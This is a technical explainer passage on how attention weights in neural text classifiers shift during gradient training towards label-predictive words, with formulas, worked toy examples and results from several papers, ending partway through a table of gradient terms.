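# How attention patterns arise during training in text classifiers

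## A text classifier with attention, and why its attention needs explaining

Text classification assigns a label to a piece of text. Examples include filtering spam, sorting news by topic, and sorting product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones (sentiment analysis). *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (Minaee, Kalchbrenner and colleagues, 2020) surveys more than 150 neural models for such tasks. Older classifiers used hand-designed features, most often word counts, which treat a text as a "bag of words" and ignore word order. Neural classifiers learn their own features. They represent each word as an embedding, a vector of learned numbers, and the simplest ones average the embeddings of all the words in a text and compute the label from that average.

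Attention replaces a plain average, in which every word counts equally, with a weighted average whose weights are learned in training. A model "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large weight. After training on restaurant reviews, "delicious" tends to have a large weight and "the" a small one, although the training data label each review without marking which words matter. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* that the training objective does not explicitly reward attention to influential words, and that researchers have built accurate classifiers that attend to irrelevant ones. Something in ordinary training must therefore favour giving influential words large weights.

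Experiments on this question return to the same five public datasets, usually cut down to two labels:

- IMDB: 50,000 film reviews, each positive or negative, typically around 180 words long.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: short film-review texts of about 18 words, rated from 1 to 5. Experimenters drop the middle rating and merge the others into negative and positive.
- Yelp: customer reviews with one to five stars, which experimenters often reduce to two labels in the same way.
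- AG News: 120,000 news articles on four topics, of which Snell and colleagues use world news and business news.
- 20 Newsgroups: roughly 18,000 posts from online discussion groups on 20 subjects. The usual task is to separate baseball from hockey, which leaves only about 1,200 training texts.

### From translation to classification

Attention was developed for machine translation. In early neural translation systems, an encoder network compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, from which a decoder network produced the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector limited translation quality, because quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. They kept one vector for every source word. For each word of the translation, a small network scored how well each source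 position matched the decoder's current state, and the decoder received an average of the source vectors weighted by those scores. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.8 to 26.8 on an English-to-French test set.

The weights also paired words in a way that made linguistic sense. When the system produced the French "zone", it aligned it with "Area" in "European Economic Area", skipping over "European" and "Economic". Nobody had supplied such pairings. The weights change smoothly with the scoring network's parameters, so the translation loss alone was enough to train that network.

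A classifier doesn't produce a translation, so it has no decoder state to compare words against. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) replaced the decoder state with a single learned vector, which they described as a fixed query, "what is the informative word". Their network used attention twice, first to combine words into sentence vectors and then to combine sentences into a document vector. On Yelp reviews, the trained network gave high weight to words such as "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible", and little weight to sentences full of words like "cocktails" and "pasta".

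### The model in formulas

*Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) analyses a version with one level of attention and two labels, y = +1 for positive and y = −1 for negative. This version is small enough to write out in full.

An encoder turns the text's embeddings into hidden states, one vector h_j for each position j. Snell and colleagues use a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the text once forwards and once backwards, keeping a running memory, so h_j can also hold information about nearby words. Sun and Lu mostly skip the encoder and use the embedding itself as h_j. This makes the mathematics far easier, but a word then has the same h_j wherever it occurs, regardless of context.

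Each position next receives an attention score, the dot product of its hidden state with a learned query vector V, divided by a fixed scaling factor λ:

a_j = V·h_j / λ

Yang and colleagues, like Snell and colleagues, insert a small neural layer between the hidden state and the query, but the next step is the same in all these models. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

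α_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, since adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Sun and Lu found a three-word text, "is this progress", in which all three words had negative attention scores. "Progress" had the highest score and so received the largest weight. They therefore read the score as a measure of a word's importance across the dataset, and the weight as the word's share of the attention within one text.

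The classifier averages the hidden states with these weights, and a final linear layer takes the dot product of the result with an output vector W. Because that last layer is linear, the same answer comes from scoring each position separately and averaging afterwards:

s_j = W·h_j

S = Σ_j α_j s_j

The polarity score s_j is the push that one position, taken alone, gives towards the positive or the negative label. S is the sentence score (the name also serves for longer texts), and its sign is the prediction. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts S into a probability σ(S) for the positive label. The loss on one text is

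loss = −log σ(yS)

and it is small when S is large and has the same sign as y.

The analysis of training uses two more quantities throughout. The remaining error, r = 1 − σ(yS), is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when S is zero and shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in the right label. The slope of the loss with respect to S is −y·r, so a text that the classifier already classifies correctly and confidently contributes little to further training.

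The signed frequency c_w comes from Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, and describes the data rather than the model:

c_w = (occurrences of w in positive texts − occurrences of w in negative texts) / (number of words in the training set)

Suppose a training set of 10,000 words contains "dull" 45 times in negative reviews and 5 times in positive ones. Its signed frequency, c_w, is −40/10,000, or −0.004. A word equally common under both labels has c_w = 0. Sun and Lu divide by the word's own count instead, which gives "dull" a value of −0.8. They treat a word as predictive if the absolute value of this ratio exceeds 0.5 and the word occurs more than five times with the corresponding label. They treat it as neutral if the ratio is within 0.1 of zero and the two counts differ by fewer than five. The choice of divisor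 matters for rare words. A word that occurs six times, always in positive reviews, has the highest possible ratio but a signed frequency of only 0.0006.

Notation varies between papers, and α and β each have two meanings. Snell and colleagues use β for their lexical probe, which is the probability that the model would give the correct label if it attended to only one position.

| Quantity | Sun and Lu | Snell and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
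|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, a_j | a_j | a_l | a_i |
| Attention weight, α_j | α_j | α_l | q_i |
| Polarity score, s_j | s_j | γ_l | E·v |
| Sentence score, S | s | no symbol | f |
| Remaining error, r | β | no symbol | g |
| Signed frequency, c_w | no symbol | no symbol | α_s |
| Lexical probe, β_j | no symbol | β_l | no symbol |

### What training changes, and where it starts

Training adjusts the embeddings, the encoder, the query V and the output vector W, although Wu and colleagues hold W fixed to make their proofs tractable. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of texts at each step. Gradient flow is the same procedure with infinitely small steps, so every parameter z follows a smooth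 path in training time τ, with dz/dτ = −∂loss/∂z. Ordinary gradient descent approximates that path numerically.

Differential equations are easier to reason about than thousands of separate updates. For this reason, *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) also uses gradient flow to study embeddings, and *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study attention in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Gradient flow does not exactly match training in practice. Sun and Lu, for example, derive their equations for plain gradient descent but run their experiments with Adagrad, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter.

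Small random starting values make every attention score close to zero, because each score adds up many small products whose random signs largely cancel. Softmax turns these nearly equal scores into nearly equal weights, so training begins close to uniform attention.

How close depends on the set-up. Wu and colleagues draw the entries of their d-dimensional vectors with variance 1/d, which gives starting scores of order 1/√d. For d = 100 that is about 0.1, and in a text of 20 words, a word that scores 0.1 above all the others gets a weight of 5.5%, compared with an equal share of 5%. Yao and colleagues study small initialisation, their term for starting entries with a standard deviation below 1/√d, which puts the scores even closer to zero. Bahdanau and colleagues set the last vector of their scoring network to zero, which makes the first weights exactly equal. In an untrained transformer,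 the score is a product of two random vectors, a query and a key. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, notes that its expected value is again about zero, so each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions.

Classifiers that use pretrained embeddings, however, have some information about word meaning from the first step of training. Snell and colleagues start from GloVe vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. Sun and Lu deliberately avoid pretrained embeddings and draw every embedding entry at random between −0.1 and 0.1.

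### Two solutions with the same loss

Suppose the review "the plot drags" has the correct label negative, and the polarity scores are 0 for "the" and "plot" and −3 for "drags". Under uniform attention each word has a weight of one third, so S = −1. The probability of the negative label is σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31.

Training can improve on this by shifting attention. If the attention score of "drags" rises to 2 while the other two stay at 0, its weight becomes e² / (e² + 2) = 0.79. The sentence score falls to −2.36, the probability of the negative label rises to 91% and the loss drops to 0.09.

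It can also keep the attention weights uniform and give "drags" a polarity score of −7.08, which again makes S −2.36, the probability 91% and the loss 0.09. A range of solutions between these two gives the same result. For example, an attention score of 1 gives "drags" a weight of 0.58, and a polarity score of −4.10 then brings S to −2.36. The loss is identical for all of these solutions because, on this review, it depends only on the product of weight and polarity score.

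The solutions give different predictions on reviews of other lengths. When "drags" appears among five neutral words, the classifier with the raised attention score gives the negative label a probability of 86%, against 77% for the one with uniform weights. But uniform attention can still reach a low loss. If every text contains one predictive word and all its other words have a polarity score of zero, larger polarity scores alone can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the lengths of the texts.

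Yang and colleagues acknowledged that if words were important or unimportant in themselves, a network without attention might do well, since it could learn to give the irrelevant ones little influence. They argued for attention because a word's importance depends on context. For example, "good" means less in a one-star review, or after "not". This argument is weaker for a model with an encoder, because the hidden state for "good" can already carry the "not" before it, and its polarity score can change accordingly. Their results are consistent with this. When they trained the same network with plain averaging in place of attention, which is what an all-zero query vector would produce, accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points lower across six datasets. On Yelp reviews from 2013, it was 67.0% with averaging and 68.2% with attention; on IMDB reviews with ten rating levels, it was 47.8%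 and 49.4%.

A classifier could therefore keep its attention close to the uniform starting point and perform almost as well. Ordinary training nevertheless usually shifts attention towards predictive words. Since many combinations of polarity and attention give a similar final loss, the explanation has to come from which of the two starts to grow first during training and how the growth of one affects the other.

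## How words become tied to labels while attention is still uniform

Polarity scores grow first. At the start of training, a classifier can lower its loss by raising the polarity score of a word that appears mostly in positive texts, even under uniform attention. Moving attention from one word to another hardly changes the sentence score until the two words have different polarity scores. Snell and colleagues analyse this first stage in a simplified model whose attention never changes, and Wu and colleagues analyse a single training step in a model that can also adjust its attention. Both analyses arrive at the same statistic, which is how much more often a word occurs with one label than with the other.

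### A classifier with fixed, equal weights

Snell and colleagues simplify their LSTM model in three ways and call the result a proxy model. They fix every attention weight at 1/L, where L is the number of words in the text. Like Sun and Lu, they replace each hidden state with the word's embedding. And they compute the output with a single linear layer, which their two-label classifier already has but their translation model does not. The proxy's output probabilities are

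p = softmax( (1/L) Σ_l W e_{x_l} )

where x_l is the word at position l and e_{x_l} is its embedding. W is now a matrix with one output vector W_o for each possible output o. The numbers that go into the softmax are called logits, and each word has its own logit for each output:

u_io = W_o·e_i

With two labels, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the polarity score of word i is s_i = u_i+ − u_i−. The single output vector in the earlier formulas corresponds to W_+ − W_−.

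An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the proxy treats a text as a bag of words. It multiplies each word's share of the text by that word's logits, adds up the results and applies softmax. This is logistic regression with word frequencies as its features. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, show that the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 or 0), multiplied by the feature. In their worked example all weights start at zero, so the predicted probability for a positive review is 0.5 and each slope is −0.5 times the feature. One feature counts the words in the review that appear on a list of positive words. The review has three, so the slope for that feature's weight is −1.5, and gradient descent raises the weight.

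The proxy differs from ordinary logistic regression only in storing its table of weights as a product of output vectors and embeddings. This doesn't limit the possible tables, because the embeddings have more dimensions (256) than there are labels (two). To compare the two methods in practice, Snell and colleagues trained a full LSTM classifier with its attention fixed at uniform and found the position with the highest lexical probe in each text. On IMDB, that position was among the top 5% according to logistic regression in 84% of cases, and according to the proxy in 81%. On SST, the figures were 46% and 39%. They attribute the gap between the methods to a penalty on large weights, which they used only for logistic regression. The much lower figures on SST suggest that individual words describe the LSTM less well there, even with uniform attention.

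### The first gradient, step by step

We want to find how fast u_io starts to grow under gradient flow on the loss summed over all training texts. Text m has L_m words, n_im of which are word i, and there are K possible outputs.

Each text pushes its own logits towards the correct output. The push ε_mo on output o is 1 − p_mo if o is correct and −p_mo if it is not, where p_mo is the predicted probability. Each word's embedding enters the text's logits in proportion to its share of the text, so the embedding of word i moves as

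de_i/dτ = Σ_m (n_im / L_m) Σ_o' ε_mo' W_o'

The output vectors move too. Each one moves towards the average embedding of the texts that have its label and away from the average embedding of the others:

dW_o/dτ = Σ_m ε_mo Σ_j (n_jm / L_m) e_j

Since u_io is the product of W_o and e_i, the product rule gives its rate of change:

du_io/dτ = W_o·(de_i/dτ) + e_i·(dW_o/dτ)

Snell and colleagues now assume that all these vectors start with independent, normally distributed entries of variance 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and they let d grow without limit. The dot product of such a vector with itself is then close to 1. Its dot product with any other vector is close to 0, with a typical size of 1/√d. In the sum for de_i/dτ, therefore, only the term with W_o survives multiplication by W_o. In the sum for dW_o/dτ, only the term with e_i survives multiplication by e_i. Both halves of the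 product rule reduce to the same expression:

Σ_m (n_im / L_m) ε_mo

Wide random vectors also make every starting logit close to zero, so every output starts with probability 1/K. The push is then 1 − 1/K for the correct output and −1/K for the rest. To add up the pushes, define a table of co-occurrences:

C_io = Σ n_im / L_m, over all texts m whose correct output is o

An occurrence of "good" in a ten-word positive review adds 0.1 to C for "good" and the positive label; an occurrence in a 200-word review adds 0.005. (IBM Model 1, a statistical translation model from 1993, starts from the same table.) The sum of pushes equals C_io minus the average of C_io' over all outputs o', and since it appears twice,

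du_io/dτ = 2 (C_io − average of C_io' over o')

With two labels, the positive logit grows at rate C_i+ − C_i−, the negative logit falls at the same rate, and the polarity score grows twice as fast. In their main text, Snell and colleagues give the rate 2(C_io − average) for the probability that word i alone assigns to output o, but in their appendix they derive it for the logit. This section follows the appendix. The probability initially changes K times more slowly than the logit, because softmax scales the logit's changes by 1/K when all K outputs are equally likely.

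The assumption of wide random embeddings matters because overlapping embeddings mix the effects of different words. If e_i·e_j is not zero, the counts of word j also move the logits of word i, in proportion to the overlap. Random embeddings with 300 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, with either sign. This is harmless for a common predictive word, but for a rare word, the combined effect of thousands of other words may be larger than the effect of its own count. The full classifiers of Snell and colleagues start from pretrained GloVe vectors, which overlap systematically because words from similar contexts have similar vectors. With these vectors, "superb" can gain a positive polarity score from the counts of "excellent".

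### An example with four reviews

For example, a training set might have two positive reviews, "good film" and "good plot", and two negative ones, "bad film" and "bad plot". Each occurrence of a word adds 0.5 to its table entry for that review's label. "Good" occurs twice, both times in positive reviews, so its C is 1 for the positive label and 0 for the negative one. The average over the two labels is 0.5, so its positive logit grows at rate 2(1 − 0.5) = 1. "Film" has 0.5 under each label, so its logits do not change.

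| Word | C, positive label | C, negative label | Initial growth of positive logit | Signed frequency, c_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After a short training time of τ = 0.1, "good" has a polarity score of about 0.2 and "film" still has a score of 0. The sentence score of "good film" is their average, 0.1, which gives the positive label a probability of 52.5%. The classifier now classifies all four reviews correctly, although it still attends to "film" as much as to "good".

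These rates hold only at the start, when the remaining error is 0.5 on every text. Suppose "good film" and "bad plot" each occur twice in the training set, while "bad film" and "good plot" still occur once. "Film" now appears in two positive reviews and one negative review, so its positive logit starts to grow at rate 0.5, against 1.5 for "good". It grows only because "film" often appears next to "good". Ordinary logistic regression gradually corrects this mistake. The positive score of "film" makes "bad film" harder to classify, so the error on that review shrinks more slowly and the review gains relatively more influence on the score of "film". The polarity score of "film" levels off at about 0.69 (ln 2), while that of "good" keeps growing. A word's polarity score can thus depend more on the words that appear with it early in training than at the end.

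An imbalance between the labels has a similar effect. If three quarters of the reviews are positive, even "the" occurs more often with the positive label and starts to gain a positive polarity score. Logistic regression usually includes a constant that can account for the imbalance, but the proxy has none. The problem disappears when the labels are equally common, as in IMDB.

### One training step with attention in the model

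Wu and colleagues reach nearly the same result without fixing the attention weights. They train the query V and the embeddings from random starting values and keep the output vector fixed. It has length 1; they write it as a lower-case v, and it plays the part of W in the earlier formulas. All texts have the same length, and the loss is the average over texts. Their Lemma 4.1 describes one step of gradient descent with step size η:

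new e_w = old e_w + (η/2)·c_w·v + a small error

Each word's embedding moves along the output vector v by an amount proportional to the word's signed frequency c_w. Since v has length 1, the word's polarity score changes by (η/2)·c_w, where the factor of one half is the error at the start of training. In the four-review example with η = 1, the score of "good" rises by 0.125 and the score of "bad" falls by the same amount.

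When all n texts have the same length, the signed frequency comes straight from the co-occurrence table:

c_w = (C_w+ − C_w−) / n

For "good" this is (1 − 0)/4 = 0.25. The two analyses therefore find the same statistic, although their constants differ. Snell and colleagues sum the loss over texts instead of averaging it, which accounts for a factor of n. They also train both the output vectors and the embeddings, which doubles the rate. The rate doubles again because the squared length of W_+ − W_− is 2 rather than 1. The statistics differ when texts have different lengths, because C gives more weight to words in short texts.

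The lemma holds with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least 256 and at least (2 log(|S|²/δ))², where |S| is the number of words in the vocabulary. The error is then at most 11·η·d^(−1/4). For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a 1% chance of failure, d must be at least about 2,100. Even with 10,000 dimensions, the bound on the error is 1.1η. A word like "dull" in the earlier example, with a signed frequency of −0.004, moves by only 0.002η, so the lemma alone doesn't guarantee that the counts outweigh the error. But the bound is very loose for rare words, because every error term in the gradient contains the word's own frequency, which makes the error small along with the update. For "dull", the actual error at this width should be of the order of 1% of the update.

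The same step barely moves the query. Changing V can affect the loss only by shifting attention from some words to others. If 10 percentage points of attention move from "film" to "good", the sentence score changes by 0.1 times the difference between their polarity scores. At the start, polarity scores are random numbers of order 1/√d. If the two words' scores differ by 0.01, the shift changes the sentence score by 0.001, in a random direction. Once "good" has a polarity score of 1 and "film" still has 0, the same shift changes the sentence score by 0.1.

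An embedding, by contrast, changes the sentence score directly through its dot product with the output vector, which has length 1 from the beginning. Wu and colleagues prove that the gradient for the query has a length of at most 8·d^(−1/4), which shrinks towards zero as d grows, whereas the c_w/2 in the gradient for an embedding does not depend on d. The step also leaves the attention scores close to their starting values. The embedding of "good" has moved along v, but V still points in a random direction almost perpendicular to v, so its dot product with the embedding hardly changes. After one step, the polarity scores reflect the data, but attention is still close to uniform.

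Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) found the same order of events in transformers that learn to predict the next word, in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. With a small step size η, the output matrix first comes to reflect counts of which word follows which, minus an average. This change is proportional to η, while the leading change in the attention matrix is proportional to η⁴.

### What word counts miss

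Signed frequency depends on how common a word is as well as on how well it predicts the label. A word that occurs 600 times in positive reviews and never in negative ones has a surplus of 600 positive occurrences, and so does a word that occurs 10,300 times in positive reviews and 9,700 times in negative ones. In texts of equal length, their polarity scores therefore start to grow at the same speed, although the second word is nearly useless for predicting the label. The score of a word that occurs only three times, always in positive reviews, starts to grow 200 times more slowly than theirs.

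*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a linear model that predicts each word from the one before it. Gradient descent corrects the weights for each word at a rate proportional to the word's frequency. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word is roughly 1/k times as frequent as the most common one. With the step size used in the paper, gradient descent learns the weights for the most common word in one step, but needs about 700 steps to halve the error in the weights for the thousandth most common. The model uses a squared loss and has no class labels, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a classifier, but both models learn rare words slowly because a word's parameters receive a gradient only from texts that contain it.

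The choice of training method can change this. Kunstner and Bach also study sign descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. For large vocabularies with realistic word frequencies, it needs far fewer steps than gradient descent to reach a low error. Adagrad, the method in Sun and Lu's experiments, divides each gradient by the accumulated size of that parameter's gradients. The first step of standard Adagrad is therefore a step of sign descent. Rare and common predictive words then start at about the same speed, because the word counts affect the direction of the first update but not its size.

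Rare words also have unreliable counts. A surname that happens to occur only in two positive reviews looks perfectly predictive. Snell and colleagues replace words that occur fewer than three times in the training texts with a single "unknown" symbol, while Wu and colleagues remove those that occur fewer than 50 times in their review datasets. A word that never occurs in training has no counts, and its embedding keeps its starting value.

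More data would help with rare words, but not with negation. Suppose the training texts are "good" and "not bad", both positive, and "bad" and "not good", both negative. "Not" has the same count under each label, so its polarity score stays at zero. "Good" has C = 1 for the positive label and 0.5 for the negative one, so it becomes positive, while "bad" becomes negative, and the classifier gets both "not good" and "not bad" wrong. Other polarity scores can get three of the four texts right, but none can get all four. To classify "good" and "bad" correctly, the classifier has to score "good" higher than "bad", which also makes "not good" score higher than "not bad".

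A traditional remedy is to change the words before counting them. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes adding the prefix NOT_ to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark. "Didn't like this movie" becomes "didn't NOT_like NOT_this NOT_movie", so "NOT_like" can build up its own counts in negative examples. An LSTM encoder can learn to do something similar, but the proxy has no encoder.

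Word order matters in other ways too. "Slow but moving" and "moving but slow" contain the same words, so any bag-of-words model gives them the same score, although the first is more favorable. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules* (2018) identifies negation and sentences of the form "A but B" as the constructions that simple bag-of-words methods cannot handle, though it notes that these methods perform well on sentiment overall. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their theory, which covers how often words occur but not how they depend on one another.

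How much this lowers accuracy depends on the texts. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up*, used the NOT_ prefix on 1,400 film reviews, half of them positive. When they left it out in preliminary tests, performance fell only slightly on average. A full-length review usually contains many opinion words, so a few negated ones seldom decide the label, but one "not" can reverse the label of a single sentence.

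## How word-label ties pull attention towards predictive words

Once words have different polarity scores, attention shifts towards those that support the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives the speed of this shift for each word in a text.

### The gradient of an attention score

Suppose first that every position in a text has its own attention score, which gradient flow can change without affecting any other score. Raising a_j increases the weight of position j. Since the weights must sum to one, it also takes weight from every other position, in proportion to the weight already there:

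∂α_j/∂a_j = α_j(1 − α_j)

∂α_k/∂a_j = −α_j·α_k, for k ≠ j

Multiplying each of these changes by the polarity score of its position, and adding them up, gives the change in the sentence score:

∂S/∂a_j = α_j s_j − α_j Σ_k α_k s_k = α_j(s_j − S)

The slope of the loss with respect to S is −y·r, so under gradient flow

da_j/dτ = y·r·α_j·(s_j − S)

S is the attention-weighted average of the polarity scores. A position's attention score rises if its polarity score is above S in a positive text or below S in a negative text. In both cases, the position supports the correct label more than the text as a whole does.

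In the negative review "the plot drags", with polarity scores of 0, 0 and −3 and uniform attention, S is −1 and the remaining error r is 0.27. The attention score of "drags" therefore rises at a rate of −1 × 0.27 × 1/3 × (−3 + 1) = 0.18, while the scores of "the" and "plot" each fall at a rate of 0.09. The three rates add up to zero, as they do in any text. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) concludes that, in general, these updates can only redistribute attention and cannot favour all positions at once.

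If all polarity scores in a text are equal, each equals S and every rate is zero. Attention then does not change, however large the error.

The factor α_j slows the process in long texts. For a single predictive word with weight α among words with a polarity score of zero, the rate is proportional to α(1 − α). Under uniform attention, this product is 0.22 in a text of three words, 0.048 in a text of 20 and 0.006 in a text of 180, the typical length of an IMDB review. The rate grows as the word gains weight and peaks when it has half of the attention.

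A weakly predictive word can also lose attention to a more predictive one. Take a positive review of four words in which "superb" has a polarity score of 3, "nice" has 1 and the other two have 0. Under uniform attention S is 1, so the attention score of "nice" does not change at first. As attention moves to "superb", S rises above 1 and the attention score of "nice" begins to fall, even though "nice" supports the correct label.

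In *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, Litman (2025) derives the same rule for any differentiable loss. His scores are dot products before division by the scaling factor λ, so his formula has an extra factor of 1/λ. He points out that the rule is identical to a standard one in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. That rule makes a choice more likely if its reward exceeds the average reward under the current probabilities.

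Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, work the rule out for a transformer with any number of possible outputs. The place of y·s_j then goes to a dot product that measures how far the vector at position j points in the direction that lowers the loss. With more than two outputs, this is no longer the same as asking which position would give the correct output if the model attended to it alone. Snell and colleagues expect attention to move towards positions with a high lexical probe, but they call this a heuristic and give a counterexample with three outputs, the first of which is correct:

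| Position | Logits for the three outputs | Probability of the correct output if the model attends only here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 33% |
| 2 | 0, −10, 5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0, 5, −10 | 0.7% |

The best solution ignores position 1 and splits attention evenly between positions 2 and 3. Their errors cancel, the logits become 0, −2.5 and −2.5, and the correct output gets a probability of 86%. Starting from uniform attention, the general gradient rule correctly raises the scores of positions 2 and 3 and lowers that of position 1. Snell and colleagues consider such cases rare in real data. These cases cannot occur with two labels and a linear output layer, because the lexical probe is then σ(y·s_j), which always rises with y·s_j.

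### A classifier with three parameters

A toy classifier shows how the two stages follow from one set of equations. Its training set has two sequences: "0 0", which is negative, and "0 1", which is positive. Symbol 0 has polarity score b0 and symbol 1 has polarity score b1. In the second sequence, symbol 1 has attention weight p and symbol 0 has the rest. The sentence scores are

S("0 0") = b0

S("0 1") = (1 − p)·b0 + p·b1

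The first score should be low and the second high, so a simple loss is the first minus the second:

loss = b0 − (1 − p)·b0 − p·b1 = p(b0 − b1)

Gradient flow then gives db0/dτ = −p, db1/dτ = p and dp/dτ = b1 − b0. Writing g for the gap b1 − b0 reduces this to two equations:

dg/dτ = 2p

dp/dτ = g

Training starts with equal polarity scores and uniform attention, so the gap g is 0 and attention p is 0.5. At that point, g grows at rate 1 and p at rate 0. The exact solution is g = sinh(√2·τ)/√2 and p = cosh(√2·τ)/2. For small τ, this is close to g = τ and p = 0.5 + τ²/2, so the gap grows linearly and attention only quadratically. At τ = 0.1, g is about 0.10 and p is 0.505. At τ = 0.5, they are 0.54 and 0.63. In this simplified model, p reaches 1 at τ = 0.93 and keeps growing, whereas a softmax would make it level off below 1.

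The order arises because the rate of change of p equals the gap. It isn't imposed, since all three parameters can change from the start of training.

Under the same equation, attention moves away from the predictive word if the polarity scores start out wrong. With b0 = 10 and b1 = −10, the gap is −20 and p falls at rate 20. p reaches zero at τ = 0.025, when the gap has recovered only to −19.99. Once p is zero, "0 1" has the same score as "0 0", and the polarity scores stop improving too.

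Using a softmax to keep p above zero would hardly help. If p is the logistic function of one trainable score, the equations imply that the gap returns to zero only once that score has fallen to −99, where the attention weight is about 10⁻⁴³. Training would never reach that point in practice. Small errors are harmless, however, because the gap recovers quickly. If b0 starts at 0.01 and b1 at −0.01, the gap turns positive at τ = 0.02, after p has dropped by only 0.0002.

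### Training the parts in a different order

If attention depends on polarity scores for its direction, a classifier that has to train its attention first should fail. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested this on a larger version of the toy task. Their texts are random strings of varying length, and a string is positive if it contains one particular symbol, which the model has to discover. Each symbol has one attention score and one output weight, which serves as its polarity score. The model subtracts 1 from the weighted average so that strings without the symbol can have a negative score.

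Training the attention scores before the output weights provably fails for some targets when there are at least nine symbols. The model starts with uniform attention and any fixed set of output weights, takes one gradient step of any size on the attention scores, and then gets the best possible output weights. The loss still stays above a fixed positive level for at least one choice of target symbol. For every target, the loss can be brought as low as desired by taking one step on the output weights, then one large step on the attention scores, and then training the output weights further.

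Their experiments used 50 symbols, 12,500 training strings and small random starting values, and averaged the results over 50 runs:

| What the model trained, in order | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.64 | 50% |
| Output weights only | 0.74 | 86% |
| One attention step, then output weights | 0.72 | 76% |
| One output step, then one attention step | 0.47 | 100% |
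| One output step, one attention step, then output weights | 0.00001 | 100% |
| Everything together | 0.001 | 100% |

Taking the attention step too early gave lower accuracy (76%) than skipping it (86%). In a run that trained everything together, the output weights separated first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in attention between the target and the other symbols reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127.

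On one of their other tasks, however, training only the attention gave 94% accuracy. A string in this task was positive only if it contained both target symbols, and the model had four parallel attention mechanisms, each with its own output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four random sets of output weights, some may favour a target symbol from the start. Attention would then have a useful gradient immediately, as the formula predicts when polarity scores happen to differ in the right direction.

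Two other simple models learn in the same order. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a regression task in which only the last of T input vectors matters. Near the start of training, the model's output weights grow at a constant rate, and attention grows at a rate proportional to the output weights, as in the three-parameter classifier. Both rates are proportional to 1/T, so the slow initial period lasts longer for longer inputs. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025), the output vector partly learns the signal in the first gradient step, and the query aligns with the signal in the second.

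### The equations of Sun and Lu

Real classifiers cannot adjust attention scores freely. In Sun and Lu's model, which has no encoder, a word's embedding e determines both its attention score, a_e = V·e/λ, and its polarity score, s_e = W·e, so changing the embedding changes both. Changing the query V affects the attention scores of all words, and changing the output vector W affects all their polarity scores.

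Sun and Lu keep track of these side effects with two sums over all occurrences of a word in the training set:

π(e) = Σ y·r·α_j

ρ(e) = Σ y·r·α_j·(s_e − S)

The first sum measures the word's tie to the labels. At the start of training, when r is 0.5 and attention is uniform, it equals half the difference between the word's two entries in the co-occurrence table. The second sum adds up the free-score gradient from above over the word's occurrences.

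The gradient for an embedding has two parts, because the embedding affects the sentence score both through the vector that the classifier averages and through the weight that this vector gets:

de/dτ = (1/m)·[π(e)·W + ρ(e)·V/λ]

Here m is the number of training texts. Yao and colleagues split the embedding gradient in a self-attention model in a similar way, into a value, a key and a query part. The product rule, applied to W·e and V·e/λ, turns the embedding gradient and the corresponding gradients for W and V into six terms:

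ds_e/dτ = A + B + C

da_e/dτ = D + E + F

Sun and Lu write C and F as sums over every position in the training set. Grouping these positions by word, with e_w for the embedding of word w, gives a more compact form:

| Term | Formula, without the common factor 1/m | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | (V·W/λ)·ρ(e) | The embedding moves along V |
| B | ‖W‖²·π(e) | The embedding moves along W |
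| C | Σ_w (e·e_w)·π(w) | W moves |
| D | (V·W/λ)·π(e) | The embedding moves along W |
| E | (‖V‖²/λ²)·ρ(e) | The embedding moves along V |
| F | (1/λ²)·Σ_w (e·e_w)·ρ(w) | V moves |

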